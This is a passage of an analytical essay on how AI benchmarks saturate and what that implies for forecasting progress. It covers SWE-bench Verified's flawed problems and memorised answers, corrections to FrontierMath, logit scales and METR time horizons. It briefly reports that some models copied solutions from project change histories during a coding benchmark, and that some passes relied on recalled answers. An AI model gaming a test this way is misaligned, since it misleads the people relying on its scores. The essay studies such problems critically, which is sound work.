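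Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated (54.5% of those more than five years old, compared with 42.9% of those released in the previous two years), but the trend was not statistically significant. When Akhtar and colleagues modeled all the properties together, though, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors, and popularity added little once the model included age. They suspect that each year gives developers more chances to tune their models to the same test, but say their data can't establish the cause. The figure for new benchmarks may be more useful to a forecaster, since within two years more than two in five had lost much of their ability to separate the top models.

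The result on test size is partly built into the index. With scores of 94% and 90%, S is 0.90 for a benchmark of 100 questions, 0.78 for 500 and 0.46 for 5,000. Larger tests do measure small differences better, which is a good reason to build them, but they also get a lower S when the models' scores are the same.

The study found no sign that private test sets delay saturation, but this is weak evidence because only four of the benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the true rate among private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Private test sets are also meant to stop models from memorising the answers, and they can do that even when the top models score about the same.

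The evidence on answer format is better. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones, and the two groups were similar in size and age. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average.

Expert curation was the only design choice that seemed to delay saturation. Benchmarks written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, and some, such as the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, lasted for years. However, the groups differed a lot in age, which may explain some of the difference in saturation. All of these results also depend on leaderboards that were often out of date, and they describe benchmarks as of roughly the end of 2025.

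### Diagnosing a plateau

A high index shows that scores have bunched together, but not why. The table lists five possible causes and a check for each. More than one cause can apply at once.

| Cause | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Models have mastered the task | Write new items of the same kind and have experts judge the answers that pass | Scores hold up, and experts accept the answers |
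| Faulty items or settings cap the score | Audit items that every model fails, and run the reference solutions through the grader | Many items are unfair, or reference solutions fail |
| Too few items | Compare the gap between models with its standard error | The gap is smaller than about two standard errors |
| Leaked or over-practised tests | Rewrite items, and try to get models to recite the originals | Scores fall on the rewritten items, or models recite answers |
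| A real limit of current models | Have people attempt the items that models fail | People succeed where models repeatedly fail |

Sample size is the easiest to check. GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, has 198 questions. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists scores of 94.5% for that model, 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 92.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 91.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. The difference between the top two is less than half a question. The 3.2-point gap between first and last is only about 1.2 standard errors, and the test would need roughly 500 questions for a gap that size to be statistically significant at the 95% level. Anthropic averaged Mythos Preview's score over five runs, which reduces random variation in the answers but not the uncertainty from having so few questions.

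Some faults are also easy to find because testers don't need to run an AI model. ProgramBench asks an agent to rebuild 200 programs from their compiled versions and documentation. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 excludes 34 of the tasks because the original programs scored below 0.9 on the tests meant to check the copies, so even a perfect copy would have lost marks.

A benchmark's settings can distort scores as much as faulty items can. Mythos Preview scored 82% under the standard rules on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks with time limits. Anthropic measured 92.1% with corrected tasks and a four-hour limit, about four times the original. GPT-5.4 gained seven points under the same changes. A forecaster relying on the standard scores would have underestimated both models, Mythos Preview more than GPT-5.4.

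Leaks are harder to assess, because finding a question in the training data doesn't show that the leak raised the score. Anthropic found that its training data contained most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv Reasoning, a test of reading scientific charts. To measure the effect, it rewrote 100 items so that the answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same, for instance by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals, so memorised answers had apparently contributed little. Anthropic could not easily rewrite the questions in MMMU-Pro, another test with images, so it left that benchmark out of the system card.

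A simpler check for tests of web research is to run the model without web access. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, Mythos Preview answered 24% of questions correctly without tools or extended reasoning. Some of those answers came from long deductions, so Anthropic considers the figure among short responses, 15.1%, a better upper bound on memorisation.

Models can also find answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, dropped a coding benchmark after some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. Over-practice is harder to detect than either kind of leak, because a company can train on thousands of similar tasks without using a real test question. Rewritten questions won't reveal it if they keep the familiar format,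 but a new benchmark that tests the same skill in a different way might.

The plateau on Blueprint-Bench 2 looks like a real limit on what the models can do. Models have to draw the floor plans of 50 apartments from photographs. Claude Fable 5 scored 38.6%, GPT-5.5 36.2% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 33.6%, while the human baseline in Anthropic's system card was 58.6%. The models' scores are close together, but people do much better on the same apartments, so neither mastery nor a broken test explains the plateau. Fifty apartments are too few to rank the models with much confidence, but enough to show that all three are well below the human baseline.

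### The case of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how these causes can combine. Its 500 problems come from 12 public projects. A model receives a bug report and the code as it was before the repair, and writes a fix. Hidden tests check that the bug is gone and nothing else has broken. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version and removed those they considered unfair.

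Progress then slowed. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. Forecasters had expected 88% by the end of 2025.

One possible explanation was that faulty problems made higher scores impossible. Brand and Denain (2025) had already estimated how many there were in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for Epoch AI. They found 85 problems that none of the five best submissions on the public leaderboard had solved, examined 40 of them by hand, and judged 14 (35%) to be invalid. If the same rate holds for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark is faulty. If it also holds for problems that only one or two of the submissions had solved, the total rises to 10%. Brand and Denain settled on a range of 5 to 10%, which would put the highest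 possible score at 90% or more.

Epoch AI later added a second estimate, finding that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the many models it had run on the benchmark. Both estimates suggested that faulty problems could not have stopped scores at 80%. Epoch AI did not settle on a cause, but suggested that models might still be failing some problems or that the shortfall might be chance.

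The share of problems that any model has solved is a useful check for saturation, and Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard also uses it this way. But it can be too optimistic. A model with a 5% chance of passing an unfair problem by luck would have a 92% chance of passing it at least once in 50 attempts. The check also counts a problem as solved if a model remembered the answer.

OpenAI's audit was much less favourable. It covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 82 of them (59.4%) had serious flaws. Those 82 make up about 16% of the benchmark, and there may be more among the 362 problems that the audit left out. The most common flaw was a test that required details missing from the bug report. In one case the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`,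 so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for fixes to bugs that the report didn't mention.

If all 82 problems were impossible, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best score was 80.9%, so by this measure SWE-bench Verified was nearly saturated because of flaws in the test.

However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 of these problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only` that the bug report didn't ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning that Django had added it around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. Each of the three reproduced the original human fix, or details of the problem text, for at least some tasks.

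The two faults compound each other, because an unfair problem that a model can't solve without having seen the answer becomes a test of whether it has seen it. This also weakens Epoch AI's 87% figure. If that figure includes all 31 of GPT-5.2's suspicious passes, models could have legitimately solved as few as 81% of the problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores and advised other companies to do the same.

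Less than two months later, Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. R&D World (2026) lists 95.5% for Mythos 5 in June. A model that solved every sound problem would still have to pass more than 50 of the 82 flawed ones to reach 93.9%, so either many of the flaws were less serious than OpenAI thought or the model had memorized some of the answers.

To measure how much memorisation helped, Anthropic had a Claude model compare each fix with the original human one and estimate the probability that it was memorised. It then removed every problem that any tested model appeared to have memorised. At the main setting, this removed 8 to 15% of the problems in each of three SWE-bench versions. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, originally 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, shrank by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement, but accepted that its new model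 had probably memorised some of the harder problems.

That is decent evidence that most of the gain was real, but Anthropic was assessing its own model with another of its models, and the check looks mainly for copied code and comments. It might miss a model that had memorized only the name of a required parameter and wrote the rest itself, and on the unfair problems that name may be enough to pass.

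SWE-bench Verified had most plausibly stagnated in early 2026 rather than saturated. The plateau at 80% was partly a real limit of the models at the time, since a stronger model soon got past it. Unfair tests probably made the remaining problems harder, which would have made the plateau look more like a ceiling. Test conditions also contributed to the plateau. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page notes that its scores rose significantly in February 2026 after it improved the software through which models read and edit code. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

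By June 2026 the case for saturation was much stronger. The three best scores in R&D World's table are 95.5%, 95.0% and 93.9%, which give an index of 0.94 at the default α. Adding the fourth-best score, 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, lowers the index to 0.48. All four models come from Anthropic, so we can't tell from the index whether the leading companies have converged. But the top score can rise by at most five points, and 82 of the 500 problems are known to be flawed, so further gains would be almost impossible to interpret.

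Models can saturate a benchmark without mastering the task it is meant to test. About 90% of the problems would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, according to Brand and Denain, and nearly half come from Django alone. Even on these small repairs, a fix can pass the tests without being good enough to use. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the automatic grades with the decisions of project maintainers. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the original human fixes, so METR measured the AI fixes against that level instead of 100%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have accepted many of the AI fixes that passed the tests. METR also found evidence, which it considers only suggestive, that acceptance by maintainers was improving more slowly than test scores.

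OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Some of these faults could raise scores. Human reviewers found that on 9.4% of the tasks, the main problem was tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. A forecaster therefore needs to find out which broken items make a benchmark too hard and which make it too easy before subtracting any from 100% to estimate its ceiling.

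## What a saturated benchmark says about capability

Suppose a forecaster has ruled out broken questions and leaked answers, and the best models really have mastered a benchmark. Saturation by itself does little to favour fast progress over slow progress, because people who expect slow progress also expect AI to master most of today's benchmarks eventually. The useful evidence is when saturation happened, compared with when each hypothesis implied it would.

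### Early and late saturation

The table gives illustrative probabilities that the best model will have passed 90% on a hard mathematics benchmark by certain dates. The fast and gap hypotheses share a column because test scores rise quickly under both.

| By the end of | Slow | Fast or gap | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| 2028 | 25% | 90% | 3.6 |
| 2030 | 60% | 98% | 1.6 |
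| 2035 | 95% | 99% | 1.04 |

If a model passes 90% by the end of 2026, a forecaster should multiply the odds against the slow hypothesis by 10. If the score first passes 90% in 2029 or 2030, the evidence favours the slow hypothesis by more than 4 to 1, because that timing has a probability of 35% under the slow hypothesis and 8% under the other two. Learning in 2035 only that a model has passed 90% at some point should barely change the forecast.

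This comparison works only if forecasts were recorded beforehand, as they were for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) recalls an August 2025 forecast that the best score would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 94% by September 2026, more than three years early. The benchmark's makers were less surprised. When the best score stood at 50%, they expected saturation in the next year or two, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. By then they had seen several more months of rising scores than were available in August 2025. A forecaster who has already updated on those scores should update further only on the part of the result that was still unexpected.

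The event being dated also needs a precise definition. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierMath's hardest tier as saturated because the model scored 97.6%. Four other models in the same table scored between 73.2% and 87.8%, so the top models' scores still differed substantially. The date when the first model passes a fixed score is a better marker of progress because it doesn't depend on how quickly competitors catch up.

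### What scores at the ceiling leave out

Once a model reaches the ceiling, its score gives only a lower bound on its ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% by solving 40 of the 41 private problems in the hardest tier. If it had solved all 41, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it would solve at least 93% of similar problems. We would not know how it would do on much harder problems, and two models with perfect scores could differ greatly in ability.

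A saturated benchmark gives a lower bound on capability only for tasks like those in the test. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models might have seen these older vulnerabilities, so it built a version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. On that version GPT-6 Astra scored 39%, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. A forecaster who took the perfect score as a lower bound on the model's ability to attack unfamiliar software would have set the bound far too high.

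A model that scores 94% can gain at most six more points, however much it improves, so it would be the opposite mistake to conclude that AI has slowed down because its scores have. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes this point while arguing more broadly that benchmark scores can rank models but can't measure how much better one is than another.

### FrontierMath on two scales

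Converting scores to logits removes some of the distortion near 0% and 100%. The logit of a score *p* is the natural logarithm of its odds:

logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A score of 50% has a logit of 0, and each additional logit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7.

| Date | Best FrontierMath score | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024, before o3 | 2% | −3.89 |
| Late 2024, after o3 | 24% | −1.15 |
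| End of 2025 | 40.7% | −0.38 |
| September 2026 | 94% | 2.75 |

Todd admits overlooking how much the starting score matters. If progress is steady, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large an improvement as one from 10% to 20%, and much larger than one from 10% to 12%. In logits, the three rises are 0.71, 0.81 and 0.20. Counting doublings would work about as well for low scores but not for high ones, where a rise from 47% to 94% is only one doubling but a gain of 2.9 logits.

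If an AI model of ability *C* solves a problem of difficulty *D* with probability 1/(1 + e^−(C − D)), and all the problems are equally difficult, the logit of the expected score is *C* − *D*. Logits are then exactly the right scale, because the same gain in ability always adds the same number of logits. But FrontierMath ranges from undergraduate to research-level problems. On a mixed test like this, one unit of ability raises the score by less than one logit, and the size of the shortfall depends on the mix of difficulties.

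Whether progress accelerated in 2026 depends on both the scale and the starting point. OpenAI announced o3 so close to the end of 2024 that a forecaster could reasonably start the 2025 calculation before or after that announcement.

| Period | Points per month | Logits per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, starting from 2% | 3.2 | 0.29 |
| 2025, starting from 24% | 1.4 | 0.06 |
| January to September 2026 | 5.9 | 0.35 |

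Starting from 2%, progress in 2026 was 1.8 times as fast as in 2025 in points, but only 1.2 times as fast in logits. Starting from 24%, it was more than four times as fast in points and more than five times as fast in logits. Someone could therefore use accurate figures to either claim or deny a dramatic acceleration, depending on the starting point and scale they chose.

The logit scale's spacing of models depends on the assumption of a logistic curve. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that other curves can fit benchmark data just as well, and these would space the models differently. Logits also don't measure usefulness. For an autopilot, the last fraction of a percent may be all that matters, whereas an AI that makes scientific breakthroughs might be transformative even if it usually fails.

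### Whether the questions stayed comparable

The calculations above also assume that the questions stayed the same, but on 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The scores up to the end of 2025 come from the old version and the 94% from the new one. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's posts, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar.

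In May 2026, while the review was still under way, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that it had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. If no model could have solved those, the highest possible score on the old version was about 67%, and a score of 40.7% meant solving 61% of the sound problems. Rescaling the 2% gives 3%. On these rough figures, the best score rose by 0.33 logits a month in 2025 and by 0.26 in 2026, so the slight acceleration becomes a slight slowdown. If we start from o3's rescaled score instead, progress in 2026 was still about three times as fast as in 2025.

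However, o3's score is the least comparable of the four. OpenAI ran that test itself, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says OpenAI's results may have differed from Epoch AI's because OpenAI used a more powerful setup, more computing power, or a different set of 180 problems. In November 2025, Epoch AI also began letting models process ten times as much text on each problem. That probably made only a small difference, since GPT-5 had exceeded the old limit on 3% of problems and scored 25% under the old limit and 29% under the new one.

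Another worry is that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to most of the solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares that model's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its results on those Epoch AI held back. In the first three tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-back ones. In the hardest tier, it solved 25% and 55% respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the lower tiers had only 53 held-back problems, so the comparison could easily miss a real advantage.

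A competitor's results give better reassurance that privileged access can't explain most of the rise. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the first three tiers of the new version and 88% on the hardest tier. The article also compares the 88% with a score below 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 in early 2026, but that score predates the corrections, so the comparison probably exaggerates Anthropic's progress.

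The faulty problems also distorted an otherwise sensible attempt to estimate how close FrontierMath was to saturation. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) counted the problems in the first three tiers that any model had ever solved. The best single run scored 29%, but models had together solved 165 of the 290 problems at least once. Over 32 runs of GPT-5, each doubling of the number of attempts added fewer newly solved problems. Epoch AI estimated that all the available models, even with unlimited reruns, would solve less than 70% of the problems. Allowing for errors in up to 10% of the problems, it concluded that about 20% were probably out of reach.

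That left 125 problems that no model had solved. The later review corrected or removed 128 in the same tiers. How far the two groups overlap is unclear, but many of the problems that seemed beyond the models may have contained errors. If Epoch AI had not repaired them, scores would probably have levelled off below 70%, and forecasters would have had to work out whether AI had stopped improving at mathematics. So we can't use the FrontierMath series to measure the exact rate of progress, but we can be much more confident that the best models went from solving almost none of the problems to nearly all of them in less than two years.

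### Updating on three hypotheses

The date is enough to make the update. Suppose a forecaster started with probabilities of 0.4 for the slow hypothesis, 0.4 for the fast one and 0.2 for the gap, and used the first row of the table of dates. All the figures are illustrative.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of 90% by end of 2026 | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 6% |
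| Fast | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 63% |
| Gap | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 31% |

Early saturation nearly eliminates the slow hypothesis. The fast hypothesis gains 23 percentage points but remains twice as probable as the gap hypothesis, as it was before the update.

The result is fairly sensitive to the 0.05 chance of early saturation under the slow hypothesis. Some people who expect slow progress in general might have made an exception for mathematics, where a program can check the answers. If they gave early saturation a 15% chance, the slow hypothesis would have a probability of 17%. If no model had passed 90% by the end of 2026, the probabilities with the original figures would have been 56% for slow, 29% for fast and 15% for the gap.

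Epoch AI found that respondents to the AI Digest survey who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. This also fits the idea that benchmark scores can't distinguish fast progress toward human-level AI from a gap between scores and broader capability.

### From test questions to open problems

The fast and gap hypotheses differ on whether the ability behind the scores transfers to open-ended work. Mathematics is a good place to check, because researchers can compare how models do on test problems and on unsolved problems in the same subject. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original insights.

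That gap was still visible in early 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro solved half the problems in FrontierMath's first three tiers, but when Epoch AI tried it on a separate collection of unsolved problems, it solved none. It made some new observations on one of them, but the problem's author had anticipated observations of that kind and considered them relatively uninteresting.

Over the next few months the gap narrowed quickly. In May OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. In July Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with two results on prime numbers. One shows that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, down from 240. The other improves a term in a bound on large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years.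 According to Todd, AI also seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September, although formal validation could take several years. He also reports that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Mathematicians wanted these results, so in this field the gap between tests and research lasted only months. But the results don't show how often AI succeeds on the open problems it is given. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) calls such announcements "a numerator without a denominator", because companies announce successes and not failures. Companies also often don't disclose the cost or the amount of human help. At the start of the year, a database of attempts on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős showed a success rate of only 1 to 2%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

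To measure a success rate, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős problems, picked them for difficulty and interest, and included only those whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours. It must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and the other four models solved none.

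The same model scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and 3% on these conjectures. Evidently, a lot of mathematics is harder than that tier, and the 98% score did not indicate how much of it the model could do. The 3% may understate the model's ability, since a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean, especially if the proof relies on standard results that Lean's library lacks.

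The budget probably mattered too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had been settled by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Bloom estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. Forecasters should give more weight to the 17 if they want to know what AI can do at any price, and to the two if they want to know what an ordinary mathematician could get from it for a few hundred dollars.

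Mathematicians' use of AI is further evidence of transfer. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April. Some of that rise may reflect a new habit of disclosure. But 6% of the preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research, which is harder to explain by a change in disclosure habits.

Tests have been a much worse guide elsewhere. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* recalls that by 2018 language models were beating people on a reading comprehension benchmark while remaining useless for most tasks. More recently, models produced fixes that passed SWE-bench's tests but that project maintainers would have rejected. GPT-6 Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, one of the tests of professional work in OpenAI's announcement. That was more than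 double its predecessor's 18.1%, so this kind of ability was also improving quickly, though from a much lower level.

Learning on the job may be a more stubborn weakness. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) described a test in which models repeatedly played the same complex board game, and found little evidence that they learned from experience. A model that doesn't improve with experience could be a poor substitute for an employee, even if it scores well on benchmarks.

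The mathematics results therefore count against one version of the gap hypothesis, a lag in all work outside tests, but not against the other, a lag only in work that is hard to check. Suppose the forecaster divides the 31% equally between them. A run of solved open problems might have a 50% chance under the fast hypothesis and under a lag only in hard-to-check work, and a 5% chance under a lag in all work and under the slow hypothesis. The fast hypothesis then rises from 63% to 78%, and a lag in all work falls from 16% to 2%. A lag only in hard-to-check work rises slightly, from 16% to 19%, and more solved conjectures would not reduce it, because proofs are about the easiest work to check.

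### How replacement tests select for failure

When models master a test, researchers replace it with one that models still fail. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, attribute this cycle to better models and to the likely presence of many test questions in the models' training data. Because leading models scored above 90% on popular tests such as MMLU, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a replacement with 3,000 expert-level questions, which it presents as the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind.

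The best model scored 8% on the benchmark in early 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, a gain of 66 points, or 3.5 logits. The best score on FrontierMath rose by 6.6 logits over a similar period. But Claude Fable 5.2 could use tools, so its score is not closely comparable to the original 8%.

The questions also changed. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that its makers cut the set to 2,500 questions in April 2025. They removed questions with confirmed errors, as well as questions that a model could answer only with a search tool, if a manual check showed that the answer was easy to find. The second rule is reasonable for a test of expertise, and the models' scores stayed about the same after the cut, but it removed some of the questions on which tools helped most.

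A harder successor, HLE-Rolling, is already available. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the version released in September 2026 replaces some easy questions with harder ones from a held-out set. Researchers are meant to switch to it once models reach the original's noise ceiling, where faulty questions hide any further improvement.

This kind of selection can lower a model's score without any change in its ability. Suppose a model always solves 700 of 1,000 questions, solves another 200 half the time, and never solves the last 100. It scores about 80%. The makers then keep only the 200 or so questions it got wrong. The same model scores about 25% on the new test, because about 100 of the remaining questions are ones it solves half the time. A better model that solves all the uncertain questions and half of the hardest ones scores 95% on the old test and 75% on the new one.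 The same improvement adds 15 points on the old test and 50 on the new one. Converting the scores to logits narrows the difference, to gains of 1.6 and 2.2, but doesn't remove it.

A low score on a new benchmark is therefore weak evidence for slow progress. Under all three hypotheses, researchers will keep looking for tasks that models fail, and for now they will find some. The kinds of task they find are more informative. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) considers it obsolete to build benchmarks from text-only questions that are easy to grade and that human experts can answer in a few hours. A new test has to drop at least one of these features, for instance by using images, much longer tasks, work that is hard to grade, or problems that no human can solve. Each of these changes makes a test slower and more expensive to build.

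A model's failure to settle a conjecture that has defeated mathematicians for decades is weak evidence about how useful AI would be in an office. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models to find the step in the manual where each part first appears. The best models scored around 40% in the spring of 2026, on a task that people seem able to finish in well under half an hour. Failures like this are better evidence for the gap hypothesis, particularly if they persist while other scores keep rising.

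## Measures that go on working after benchmarks reach their ceiling

When researchers replace a mastered benchmark with a harder one, a new record begins from a low score. A forecaster who wants to compare 2026 with 2023 needs a series that covers both years. Three candidates are the length of task a model can complete, an index that combines many benchmarks, and how accurately a model predicts text at the end of its initial training. Many forecasters also track the computing power used for training, but it has become a poorer guide.

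### Time horizons

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025. It gives AI agents a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and hires professionals to attempt the same tasks. For most tasks, the recorded length is the geometric mean of the successful people's times. METR then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. One way to write the curve is:

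ln( p / (1 − p) ) = b × log₂( H / t )

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, *H* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* is the number of logits the model loses each time the task doubles in length. At 80% success the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so:

80% horizon = H / 2^(1.39/b)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of one hour, which is close to the published figures for Claude Opus 4.6. Then *b* is 0.39, and the model should complete 65% of four-hour tasks. Its 99% horizon would be about 11 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

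The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, though people often take it for the time an AI can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. An agent's success also varies a lot among tasks of the same length, which the horizon doesn't show. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon METR first put at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

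In METR's original data, for models from 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) revised the series in January 2026, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
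| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The revised figure in the first row still uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest. The other rows show how much the choice of tasks matters. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper although the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A forecaster who shortened a timeline because the figure fell from 165 days to 131 would have been responding to a change in the test.

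The trend from 2024 is steeper on both sets of tasks, which is better evidence that progress sped up. But that trend covers a short period, and the growth rates in the table differ enough that a forecaster has to justify the choice of starting year.

### The ceiling on time horizons

Time horizons have a ceiling too, set by the longest tasks in the collection. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, but Lee notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 131 days, that interval covers about 16 months of progress. To put an upper limit on a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. Lee therefore couldn't tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real.

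A rough calculation helps explain the width. With *b* at 0.39, a change of about 10 percentage points in a success rate near 50% changes the horizon by a factor of two. If a model completes about half of the 31 longest tasks, the standard error of that success rate is about 9 points, which corresponds to nearly a factor of two in the horizon.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd used other scores to predict that the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, would have a 50% horizon of around 40 hours and an 80% horizon of around six. METR could not check the first prediction because the longest task in the collection took 30 hours. When it added the model in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Naam gives the model's 80% horizon as four hours, which is less than Todd predicted but four times the one hour Todd gives for Opus 4.6. The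 80% horizon is the better one to follow when models approach the ceiling, because it depends on shorter tasks.

The series also has gaps. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, METR doesn't test every model, and in mid-2026 its page still listed no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

METR published a larger update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that measuring them is becoming more difficult. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially. A single time horizon can't represent both this growth and the models' worse performance on work that called for judgment. METR asked the models to design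 new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### What human time measures

Critics of METR's chart object to the tasks, the people and the unit. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are too artificial to be much evidence about automation. A computer grades every task, none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. METR had already listed these differences. It replies that nobody should read an eight-hour horizon as the ability to automate jobs, and it has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. METR therefore concedes most of Witkin's point about the level of the horizon. That doesn't settle whether the trend on clean tasks can help predict the trend on messy ones. METR has found similar exponential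 trends in other domains, though at very different levels.

Witkin also complains that the human times come from a small and biased sample. METR says it hires skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They don't know the project beforehand, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors and thinks their times probably overestimate what an expert would need in an ordinary job. The times could also be too short, because METR averages only successful attempts. If the slower workers fail a task, it will look shorter than it is.

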